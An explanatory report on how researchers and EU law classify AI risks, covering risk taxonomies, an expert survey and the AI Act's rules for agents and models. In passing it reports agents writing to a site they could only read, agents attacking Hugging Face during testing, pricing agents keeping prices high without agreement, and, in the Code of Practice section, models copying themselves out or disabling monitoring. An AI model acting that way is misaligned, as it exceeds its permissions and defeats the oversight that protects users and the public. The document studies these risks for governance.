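A town could fairly easily measure how much it depends on its AI agent. Once a year, its caseworkers could process a week's claims from the original documents without the agent, while the town recorded how many they finished and how many they got right. Service would be slower that week, but the staff would get some of the practice they had lost by relying on the agent.

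## How researchers classify and rank these risks

A town with one auditor cannot look for every kind of harm at once. She could recalculate old benefit awards, check what the agent has permission to do, or time how long the caseworkers would need to take over if it failed. Her choice depends on which harms she considers likely and serious. Researchers have published dozens of schemes for sorting such harms, and the schemes differ mainly in what their creators wanted to find out, such as who caused a harm, what failed or how much control people have lost. (The EU's AI Act has risk classes of its own, but they exist to determine which legal duties apply.)

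### Sorting by cause

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of AI risks that other researchers, companies and governments have described. Peter Slattery of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and colleagues launched it in 2024. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that it contains 1,725 risks from 74 earlier classifications.

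These entries were hard to combine because some described how a disaster might begin, such as people creating a dangerous AI by mistake, while others named a single flaw, such as noisy training data. Slattery's team therefore built two schemes, one to classify risks by cause and one by subject.

The scheme for causes records whether a person or an AI system brings about the harm, whether the harm is an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal, and whether it happens before or after deployment. Of the 777 risks in the first edition, 51% were attributed to AI systems and 34% to people. About as many were classed as intentional (35%) as unintentional (37%), and the intent behind the rest was unspecified. These percentages describe what people have written about AI and don't measure the harm it has done.

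The classification by subject lists 24 risks, five of which cover most of what can go wrong with autonomous decisions. "Lack of capability or robustness" means that a system does not perform reliably under varying conditions. "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" includes specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation. "Multi-agent risks" include collusion and cascading failures. A town that slowly comes to depend on its AI agent would fall under "overreliance and unsafe use" or "loss of human agency and autonomy".

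Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, were more interested in who is accountable. Their *TASRA* (2023) covers only harm to society as a whole and sorts it with a decision tree. If no single group of people was mainly responsible, the harm results from "diffusion of responsibility". If a group was responsible but did not aim to do harm, the type depends on what its members expected:

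- They expected the system to have little effect, and it was "bigger than expected".
- They expected a large and beneficial effect, and it was "worse than expected".
- They knew about a harmful side effect and carried on, which is "willful indifference".

The tree's other two types are criminal and state weaponisation, which involve deliberate harm.

If benefit software miscalculates holiday pay and underpays families across a country, the failure can be classified in four ways, depending on how it happened. If a student wrote the software as an experiment and 300 towns copied it, its effect was bigger than expected. If a ministry commissioned it to help every claimant, its effect was worse than expected. If the supplier learned of the error and kept selling the software, that was wilful indifference. If 300 towns each built their own version and nobody was in charge, responsibility was diffuse.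 The families may be short by the same amount in all four cases, so an investigator can tell them apart only from evidence of what people knew and decided.

### Sorting by technical failure

To repair software, an engineer needs to know which part failed. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, published its *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* in 2025. The team drew on its tests of agents and on interviews with specialists inside and outside the company.

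Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures separates security failures, such as an attacker planting false entries in an agent's memory, from safety failures, such as an agent misinterpreting its instructions. It also separates failures that are new with agents from older ones that agents can make worse. It classes misinterpreted instructions as an older failure and "organisational knowledge loss", in which a firm delegates so much that its staff no longer know how the work is done, as a new one. The hypothetical town that had only four caseworkers left closely matches this new failure. Much of the rest of the taxonomy concerns attackers and therefore misuse. The taxonomy does not estimate how often each failure occurs.

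The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) classifies failures in systems where several agents share a task. Cemri, Pan and colleagues published it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They ran popular multi-agent systems on tasks such as programming and mathematics and recorded each run in full. Expert annotators then read about 150 of these records without a fixed list of errors, using a method sociologists call grounded theory. They named each kind of failure as they found it, compared it with earlier ones, and continued until further records revealed no new kinds.

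Next, three annotators independently labelled the same records, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then used the finished definitions to label more runs, eventually over 1,600.

The classification divides 14 kinds of failure into three groups. System design problems, such as an agent disobeying its task specification or losing part of the conversation, made up somewhat more than 40% of failures. Problems between agents, such as one ignoring another's input or failing to ask for clarification, made up about a third. The rest were verification problems, such as stopping too early or checking the result badly.

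MAST rests on better evidence than a list experts draw up from memory. A kappa of 0.88 shows that people can apply the labels consistently, but not that the list is complete. Some failures also go unnoticed in tasks with a checkable answer, because an agent that repeats a mistake in the answer key counts as correct.

### Sorting by harm, course and reach

Uuk and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), sorted risks by what society stands to lose. They started from the AI Act's idea of systemic risk, reviewed 86 papers and found 13 categories: control, democracy, discrimination, the economy, the environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. They also listed 50 sources of these risks.

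This list is useful to a government deciding which ministry should act, but less useful to an engineer, because a category such as "fundamental rights" contains harms with different causes. The categories also overlap, because a permanent loss of control would be an irreversible change and would also shift power.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each risk along seven dimensions rather than assigning it to a single category.

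| Dimension | Possible descriptions |
|---|---|
| Intent | Deliberate or accidental |
| Competency | The system succeeds at something people don't want, or fails at something they do |
| Entity | People, AI or a combination causes the harm |
| Polarity | One agent causes the harm, or several do by interacting |
| Linearity | A direct chain of events, or feedback and cascades |
| Reach | Only those involved in the activity suffer, or outsiders do too |
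| Order | A direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect |

The description is meant to help people choose a remedy. Chin recommends checking who the customers are for deliberate harm, and analysing the causes of past failures for accidents. Inspecting components one at a time may be enough for a direct chain of events, but he recommends safety engineering methods that examine the whole system for cascades.

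Chin applied the dimensions to six catastrophic risks, and his results show that this takes a lot of judgement. He describes the competency behind a gradual loss of control as "variable" in the text but "competent" in the summary table. He also classifies the reach of chemical and biological weapons as internal, meaning the harm stays largely with those involved, although such weapons would kill bystanders. Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective and that other dimensions may be useful.

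### Degrees of lost control

People use "loss of control" for events as minor as an AI agent sending an unwanted email and as severe as human extinction. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes three degrees of loss of control based on how severe the harm is and how long it lasts.

A "deviation" is unwanted behaviour whose harm is too small or too brief to amount to a national emergency. In a "bounded" loss of control, the harm is severe, but people can still regain control, though doing so may require great sacrifices. In a "strict" loss of control, they can never regain it. This may involve human extinction but does not have to.

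Stix and colleagues argue that society can become vulnerable before anything goes wrong, once AI systems have enough access and authority to do severe damage. A malfunction or a misaligned goal could then be enough to cause that damage. They therefore suggest limiting where organisations deploy AI, what resources it can use and what it has permission to do. These limits don't require researchers to be able to predict how a model will behave.

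Severity and persistence do not always rise together. The town with four remaining caseworkers cannot stop using its agent for a year, but the agent may be underpaying people by only €60 a month. The town's dependence does little damage until the agent fails badly.

### Four cases, eight ways to classify them

Four cases show how the schemes differ. In the first, a town's agent misreads a document and wrongly refuses a benefit claim. In the second, agents built on the same model make that mistake in towns across a country. In the third, managers of competing shops tell their pricing agents only to pursue long-term profit, and the agents keep prices high without any agreement. In the fourth, the DSEwiki episode, OpenAI's agents posted to a website they had permission only to read. The schemes' creators did not classify these cases, so the entries below apply their published definitions.

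| Scheme | One wrong refusal | The same refusal nationwide | Pricing agents that raise prices together | Agents that write where they may only read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT repository, by cause | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Same as for one refusal | AI, intent unclear, after deployment | AI, intentional, before deployment |
| MIT repository, by subject | Lack of capability or robustness | Same as for one refusal | Multi-agent risks | AI pursuing its own goals |
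| Critch and Russell | No place: too small | Worse than expected, or diffusion of responsibility | Diffusion of responsibility, if widespread | No place: too small |
| Microsoft | Misinterpretation or false output | Same as for one refusal | No clear place | Insufficient isolation |
| MAST | Poor verification, if several agents share the work | Same as for one refusal | No place | Disobeying the task specification |
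| Uuk and colleagues | No place: too small | Fundamental rights | Economy, if widespread | Control, if the harm were larger |
| Chin (intent, competency, polarity) | Accidental, failure, one agent | Same as for one refusal | Accidental, success, several agents | Accidental, success, several agents |
| *Loss of Control Playbook* | Deviation at most | Deviation, or bounded if severe | Deviation at most | Deviation |

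The schemes are most consistent in how they classify a single refusal. Those with a category that covers it count it as an accident in which the system failed to do its task.

The classifications differ most on the wiki posts. The MIT repository defines an outcome as intentional if it is expected from pursuing a goal, and the agents' posts appear to fit that definition. Chin uses intent to separate accidents from misuse by people, so the same posts count as an accident because OpenAI did not want its agents to post. Anyone who searches a database for "unintentional" harm could therefore miss one of the best-documented examples. The posts are also classed as "before deployment" because OpenAI was training or testing the agents, but that label suggests nobody outside the company could have noticed them.

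The pricing agents have no clear place in the two technical schemes, Microsoft's and MAST, because each agent did what its owner asked. MAST covers agents that fail at a shared task, whereas these agents work for rivals. Neither scheme would lead an engineer to this problem, but the MIT repository would, because its definition of multi-agent risks mentions collusion.

Five of the eight rows have the same entry for the nationwide refusal as for a single refusal, because those schemes describe what happened in each town, and the same thing happened in every town. Uuk and colleagues' categories and Critch and Russell's tree do take the larger scale into account, but an official could not learn from either that the towns share a model. None of the MIT repository's 24 definitions mentions many organisations making the same mistake. A town that logs its agent's errors would do well to record the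 model and version beside the type of error, so that somebody can later compare its log with those of other towns.

### An early European ranking

Sorting harms does not show which ones deserve the most attention. The Joint Research Centre's *Risks on the Horizon* (2024) was an early attempt to rank future risks to the EU, only some of which involved AI. The centre's staff wrote ten short stories about possible futures, and more than 60 workshop participants traced what might follow from each. This process yielded a list of 40 risks. In a separate survey, 92 participants rated how severe each risk was and how many people it could affect.

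They considered three of the 40 potentially existential for humanity: environmental degradation, environmental disasters and "loss of power by humans". The report places the last in a group called "end of dominance of humans", which covers increasing reliance on AI but also campaigns to give animals and ecosystems legal rights, so the rating is not a judgement about AI alone.

The survey also did not measure how likely the risks were. It defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature end of intelligent life originating from Earth, but people could lose power and still survive. The survey is useful mainly as evidence that the Commission's own researchers took this possibility seriously in 2024, before agents were widely used.

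### What 272 experts expected by 2030

Saeri and colleagues asked experts directly about probability in a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the MIT repository's 24 risks.

For each risk, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations take no additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective ones. Without additional measures, participants gave catastrophic harm an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

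| Risk | Experts with relevant knowledge | Catastrophe, no additional measures | Catastrophe, practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

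Several of these figures have little to do with unintended consequences. Weapons and cyberattacks are misuse by definition. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and failures, so its 21.5% cannot be split between deliberate and accidental harm. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems. Slattery, a co-author of the study, called it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*.

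Of the risks closest to autonomous decisions, AI pursuing its own goals had the highest figure in the table. The other four (unreliable performance, multi-agent risks, overreliance and loss of human agency) each had a probability of catastrophe between 5% and 10% with practical measures. Experts ranked overreliance 20th for severity, but it came eighth when all of them chose the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some participants cared about effects that the severity scale did not capture well, and a slow loss of skill could be one of these.

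The written comments help explain the moderate figures for multi-agent risks. One participant called them "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk in themselves. Another feared that people would come to depend on millions of interacting agents and could no longer switch them off to find a fault. This scenario combines cascading failure with gradual dependence, and a survey that covers the 24 risks separately cannot easily record such a combination.

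Participants also considered AI users and the people affected by AI decisions the most vulnerable. They thought public authorities and developers of general-purpose models were the most responsible for acting. One participant thought that deployers were mainly responsible for choosing a reliable enough system, but that developers had to tell them how reliable it was and were failing to do so.

### Who answered, and what counted as a catastrophe

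People who study AI risks for a living may be more worried about them than other experts are. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people, whom they found through a database and recommendations from colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves through a public form or came through professional networks. More than two-thirds of those who named their type of employer worked at universities or other research organisations, and only nine people worked at leading AI companies. About 79% came from Europe or North America.

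Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, which could have strengthened the effect. Someone who has spent years working on multi-agent failures has probably thought of more ways for them to end in disaster. The number of raters also varied by risk, and only 34 participants said they knew about environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10% even with practical measures.

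The figures are averages, and the participants disagreed most about the extreme outcomes. A 10% average could mean everybody said 10%, or one person in five said 50% and the rest said zero. The two cases would call for different responses, because in the second most experts would see no danger.

"Catastrophe" was also a broad term. It covered more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of the world's annual economic output. Participants could also choose this level for harm to democracy, privacy or infrastructure, among other areas. The scale's example for infrastructure was "multiple countries without power", which, read literally, describes the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, even though it was largely over by the next morning. A stricter participant would have required the "continental to global" collapse also included in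 the scale.

Some of the breadth was deliberate. Saeri and colleagues originally planned a financial threshold of $10 billion but raised it because some risks, such as cybercrime, already cost more than that each year. They acknowledge that the different kinds of catastrophe may not be equally bad.

The definition has a large effect on the result. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that counted only events killing more than about 800 million people, where estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Those forecasters were answering a much narrower question, so the gap between their estimates and the study's does not show that either group was wrong. The study's averages were also within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms, but this is a loose match, since 10% and 1% would meet the same standard.

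The separate figures also cannot be added to get a total. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If they tended to happen together, the chance could be far lower, though not below the 21.5% estimated for dangerous capabilities alone. Participants did not estimate this total, and Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high one from their results. Taken literally, though, the averages imply a chance of more than one in five that AI contributes to a catastrophe, in this broad sense, by late 2030.

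Saeri and colleagues say the percentages summarize what experts believe and are not measured frequencies. Slattery told Burnham that the team was "not saying these things are definitely going to happen". But the team also argues that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That comparison depends on the experts' ability to estimate rare events, for which they had no track record.

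The survey is better evidence of which risks respondents prioritise than of how likely those risks are. It ended before the posts on DSEwiki and the attack on Hugging Face in 2026, so the 9% figure for AI pursuing its own goals does not reflect either event.

### The case for slower, more manageable harm

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a more capable model does not immediately change how people work. Someone has to build a useful product from it, and organisations have to adopt that product and then reorganise around it. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines.

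Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, because regulators, insurers and customers demand proof that a system is safe. This would give people time to find faults while the damage is still small. They also think competition can reward caution. Uber sold its self-driving business after one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, while Waymo, which had a better safety record, kept expanding.

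A misaligned AI system would also need power before it could cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that organisations would grant it such power before it had proved reliable in less important work. Even if its goals were wrong, organisations could limit its permissions, monitor it and build in ways to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of control.

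They still expect AI to worsen problems such as discrimination, inequality and the concentration of power, as earlier technologies have. They recommend making society more resilient to many kinds of failure, and they oppose restricting AI to a few trusted companies because one company's mistake could then affect everyone.

Surveys of European and British firms support the claim about adoption, since full automation appears rare. Other evidence fits less well. The agents that posted on DSEwiki and attacked Hugging Face were still in training or testing, so slow adoption by customers did not prevent the harm. Amazon's outage with Kiro also suggests that organisations do not always wait for proof before they give an agent authority.

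Small errors in ordinary decisions fit the normal-technology view well. The Dutch benefits scandal ruined families without any generative AI. Slow adoption gives towns time to find such errors, but somebody has to look for them.

The two views are also closer than the Delphi study's headline suggests. The World Health Organization estimates that road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year. Cars are a normal technology, yet that many deaths counts as a catastrophe on the scale the 272 experts used.

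## How European law sorts AI systems and models by risk

The EU's AI Act attaches different duties to each risk class, so the class of a benefit agent determines whether its supplier must assess its risks, document it and register it before a town uses it. Researchers, by contrast, can put one incident into several categories and disagree about them without changing anyone's obligations.

The Act classifies AI systems and AI models separately. A system is a finished product, such as the agent that handles housing-benefit claims, and its class depends on its purpose. A model is the component that produces the agent's text and tool calls. The same model may also run a shop's chatbot and a programmer's assistant, so the Act classifies it by capability and reach. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent built on another company's model therefore comes under two sets of rules, one for the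 company that made the model and one for the company that built the agent.

### How the Act sorts systems

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, describes four levels of risk. The law bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in schools and workplaces. Most of these practices are deliberate, but the ban on harmful manipulation also covers manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour without anyone intending it, so it can apply to an unintended consequence. In its guidance on agents, the Commission highlights this ban and a related one on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and notes that developers may need to build in safeguards to comply.

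Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a surgical robot, that needs an outside safety assessment under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I. It can also be high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

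Systems that interact with people or generate content must meet transparency requirements, such as making clear to people that they are dealing with AI. A high-risk system that chats with job applicants must meet these requirements too, although the official pyramid diagram suggests that each system belongs to only one tier. The Act places very few requirements on the remaining systems, but other laws still apply to them.

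The list in Annex III is exhaustive. A pricing agent that keeps petrol expensive, a coding agent that deletes a live environment and a shopping agent that orders the wrong boiler are normally not high-risk, however much damage they do. The Commission reviews the list every year and can propose additions, within limits set by the Act.

### Dates after the 2026 omnibus

The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The AI part of the EU's digital omnibus postponed them, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, six days before that deadline. These are the main dates now:

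| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, and enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
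| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in the products covered by Annex I |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which turn general requirements such as "accuracy" into something a company can test. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

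The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the high-risk rules do not apply to systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A town that buys its benefit agent early enough could therefore use it for several years before these rules cover it.

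### One model, three uses

Suppose a software company sells an office agent that can read documents, send emails and edit calendars and case files. It runs on a large general-purpose model, and a town uses it in three departments.

The planning department uses the agent to book meetings between colleagues. Annex III does not list this use, so the agent is not high-risk in that department. If it writes to people outside the office, transparency duties may apply.

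The personnel department has the agent read 300 CVs and pick the best 20 applicants. Annex III covers systems that analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so the agent is now high-risk. The European Commission's draft examples of high-risk systems include ranking and shortlisting tools, even where a recruiter can override them, because the ranking strongly influences who gets an interview.

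The benefits office's use of the agent to decide housing-benefit claims is also high-risk, because Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce or reclaim them. The Commission's draft interprets eligibility to include the amount, so the agent's calculation for the woman with the holiday pay is still high-risk, even though she received a benefit and was only €60 a month short.

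All three departments use the same model, which may be just as likely to misread a document in each. The risk class differs because a family can lose its home over a wrong benefit decision, whereas a wrong meeting time only wastes an hour of somebody's day.

According to the draft, a system's purpose decides whether it falls under Annex III. Having a caseworker approve the results does not alter that purpose, so the system stays in the same risk class. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from high-risk status.

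### Who counts as the provider

The office agent's provider may never have meant it to decide benefit claims. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider describes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. If these present an agent as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission's draft would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly when they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's own examples show the agent sorting CVs.

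The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this a very significant expansion, which could bring providers and deployers of general chatbots and agents under the high-risk rules. Under the alternative, however, a supplier could avoid those rules with one sentence of small print and still sell the same agent to every benefits office in Europe.

If the supplier has clearly excluded benefit decisions and the town uses the agent for them anyway, the town has changed the intended purpose and becomes the provider. The law blog Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that an organisation can also become a provider by creating its own agent to sift CVs. A provider must manage the system's risks, write detailed technical documentation, assess whether the system meets the requirements and register it. A deployer's duties are much lighter and concern how it uses the system.

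This could matter greatly to the 200 municipalities that each write instructions for a benefit agent built on the same model. None of them has ever employed a programmer, but some might count as providers and have duties designed for a software company.

### When a listed use is exempt

Annex III would cover many harmless tools if it had no exceptions. Article 6(3) therefore exempts a system that falls under the list but does not materially influence the decision. It must meet at least one of four conditions:

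- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by school year.
- It improves work that a person has already completed, for instance by making the wording of a finished report clearer.
- It compares completed decisions with earlier ones to find unusual patterns, and does not replace or influence them without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment without making one, for instance by showing a caseworker the relevant regulations.

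The personnel department's agent would be exempt if it only scheduled job interviews. The European Commission's draft includes a nearly identical example, in which the system matches calendars, sends reminders and passes on requests for a sign-language interpreter, but does not help choose candidates. If the agent started to offer the best interview times to the applicants it rated highest, it would be evaluating them and the exemption would no longer apply.

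In a benefits office, a tool that shows a caseworker general rules on housing benefit can be exempt from the high-risk category because its task is preparatory. A chatbot that answers the caseworker's questions about how the rules apply to a particular applicant is high-risk, because its answers influence that applicant's case. A system that only flags suspicious claims for a person to investigate is also high-risk, because a flag can delay payment.

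A system that profiles people cannot be exempted. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability, health or economic situation. Most tools that score applicants do this, so they don't qualify for an exemption.

The provider decides whether its system is exempt. Before selling the system, it must write down its reasons and enter the system in an EU database, where a town considering a purchase can look it up. Authorities can check the reasoning and penalise a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. An honest mistake could still go unnoticed until somebody has grounds to look.

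### Linked actions and agents

An agent works in many small steps, and nearly every step looks procedural on its own. The housing-benefit agent reads a payslip, looks up an address, averages three numbers and sends a letter. A supplier could sell each step as a separate exempt tool, even though together the steps decide a claim.

The European Commission's draft guidelines would close this gap by treating several AI systems as one if they work together and their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. This explicitly includes agents that "coordinate and interact through linked actions". A component that would be exempt by itself would keep its exemption within such a system only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed results into the examination of an individual case.

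The holiday-pay error shows how hard it can be to tell a narrow procedural task from a high-risk one. The Act gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. A tool that reads €1,850 from a payslip and enters it in a field marked "income" does this, but entering the full amount there also counts the €450 in holiday pay as income. Under the draft, the tool would be part of the high-risk system because its figure is used to calculate the award. A supplier who read only the example about structured data could easily conclude that it was not.

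These guidelines are a non-binding interpretation of the law, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what Article 6 means. The European Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026. It planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. It appears not to have done so by autumn 2026, so the passages on agents may still change.

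### How the Act sorts models

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Its provider must document it, give information to the companies that build on it, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have further duties. Systemic risk here means a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the most capable models and can spread through the many products built on them.

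Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates this number by multiplying the model's parameters (its adjustable internal values) by the number of pieces of text in its training, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion pieces of text would need:

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴

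This is just below the threshold. With 20 trillion pieces of text, the result would be 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the presumption would apply. The provider could still try to persuade the Commission that its model doesn't pose systemic risk.

Training effort is easy to measure but only loosely related to what an agent can do. Connecting the smaller model to a bank's payment system would let it do more without any extra training. The Commission can therefore also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, test results and number of users. They also include its level of autonomy and the tools it can use, which the Commission says can be decisive.

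European law classifies models and systems independently. A small model that decides benefit claims can be part of a high-risk system without posing systemic risk, and a system that books meetings may carry hardly any legal duties even if it uses one of the world's most capable models.

### The four risks in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025, explains how providers can meet their duties. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed while Meta refused. According to the European Parliament's timeline, following the Code does not give a provider the legal presumption of compliance that following an official standard would. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested such a standard for models.

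The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. It names four risks that a signatory must always assess:

- The model helps people to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- The model enables large-scale or sophisticated cyberattacks.
- The model enables harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

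Weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation mostly involve somebody who wants to do harm. Loss of control is the risk that most clearly covers unintended consequences. But a cyberattack can also be unintended, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any person ordering it.

### What a provider must do about loss of control

Suppose a provider has a new model that can work for days without help. The Code requires the provider to first describe how people might lose control of the model. For example, the model might copy itself to an outside server or weaken monitoring software it was supposed to maintain. The provider then tests whether the model can do these things and whether it tends to do them. It must also consider conditions of use that make such harm more likely, such as access to tools and weak human oversight.

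The provider must also define risk levels and decide which ones it will accept. For example, it might accept a model that disables its monitoring in fewer than 1% of test runs, require extra safeguards from 1% to 10%, and refuse to release a model above 10%. If the new model disables its monitoring in 8 of 1,000 runs, the measured rate is 0.8%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.6%, so the provider can't be confident that it is below 1%. The Code requires a safety margin for such uncertainty, including the possibility that the tests missed something.

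If the risk is too high, the provider must reduce it or not proceed. The Code's examples of safeguards include training the model to behave differently, releasing it in stages and monitoring its inputs and outputs. For agents, they include ways to identify which model is acting and special protocols for communication between agents. The provider must also protect the model from theft, including attempts by the model to copy itself to outside systems. Before release, the provider sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

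The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that a provider must assign within the company: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. The people given these responsibilities need enough staff, money, information and computing power. The company must also promote a healthy risk culture, which is much harder for an outsider to verify.

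A weakness of this approach is that providers largely choose their own limits. In the example, the company set the 1% limit, not the law. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that giving providers so much discretion, and industry a role in writing standards, could weaken the constraints on agents.

### Unintended harms outside the four

The Code's four risks leave out most of the harms that autonomous decisions can cause. The rules for high-risk systems cover some of these harms, but not all. The table applies the definitions to cases from Europe and elsewhere, as if the rules for systems were already in full effect.

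| Case | Class of the system | One of the four systemic risks? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent underpays housing benefit | High-risk | No |
| Agents in 200 towns make the same error | Each one high-risk | No |
| Benefit caseworkers forget how to calculate awards | High-risk | No |
| Pricing agents keep prices high | Normally not high-risk | No |
| A coding agent deletes a live environment | Normally not high-risk | Not unless people also lose control |
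| Agents attack Hugging Face during a test | Normally none before release | Cyberattack, and possibly loss of control |

The Code also requires providers to look beyond these four risks for others that could seriously affect health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Its examples include major accidents and failures of critical infrastructure. It lists unreliable performance, discriminatory bias and collusion between AI systems as possible sources of risk. A provider could therefore decide that the same error in thousands of public offices is a systemic risk.

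It would also have good arguments for deciding otherwise. The Act limits systemic risk to risks that are specific to the most capable models, and a much smaller model could make the same error of counting holiday pay as income. The provider may not know that 200 towns use its model for housing benefit, because the towns bought their agents from other companies. Each town must assess only its own system. Neither classification might therefore cover the error, even though strict rules apply to both the model and every system built on it.

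### Whether the classes fit agents

Gardhouse and colleagues give the fullest criticism of how the Act treats agents. They argue that the Act rests on three assumptions: that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that the law can assign responsibility to separate, clearly defined roles. All three may hold for software that scores exam papers, but they are much less secure for an agent, which can use new tools, adapt its plan and pass work to other agents.

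If, a year after buying the housing-benefit agent, the town lets it order payments, the agent could do more damage, but its legal class would stay the same. Responsibility is also hard to assign, because the model's provider does not know the town's exemptions, the agent's supplier may never see the town's page of instructions, and the town cannot test how the model fills gaps in those instructions as thoroughly as the provider could. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen such information gaps between the organisations involved.

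They also find the Act's performance measures, such as accuracy and robustness, badly suited to agents. A supplier could truthfully advertise that its agent gets 99% of its steps right, but that figure is a poor guide to how many whole claims it gets right. Standards that are not yet finished could require suppliers to report success on whole tasks.

In *AI Risk Assessment*, Claudio Novelli and colleagues (2024) find the Act's categories too broad and its risk factors too ambiguous to measure the danger in a particular situation. They propose building realistic scenarios, using a method from climate research that considers the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable those people are and how well anyone can respond. An agent would then pose less risk in a town that pays emergency support within a day and corrects errors within a week than in one where an appeal takes six months, although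 Annex III puts both towns' agents in the same class.

The Commission's draft confirms that Article 6(3) does not allow such an assessment. If a listed system meets none of the four conditions, its provider cannot argue that the actual risk is small. This makes the high-risk classification more predictable and harder for a provider to avoid, which is valuable when providers classify their own products. Once a system is classified as high-risk, its provider must analyse its specific dangers. The criticism therefore applies mainly to how the law determines who must do this analysis, and least to what those providers do afterwards. It is strongest for systems outside the list, whose providers may never have to consider a scenario.

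The European Commission says the existing rules already cover agents. Nannini and colleagues think the lack of a special category for agents is deliberate, because a law tied to one technical design would soon be out of date. In their view, the duties that apply to an agent depend on where it operates, what external actions it takes and whose rights it affects.

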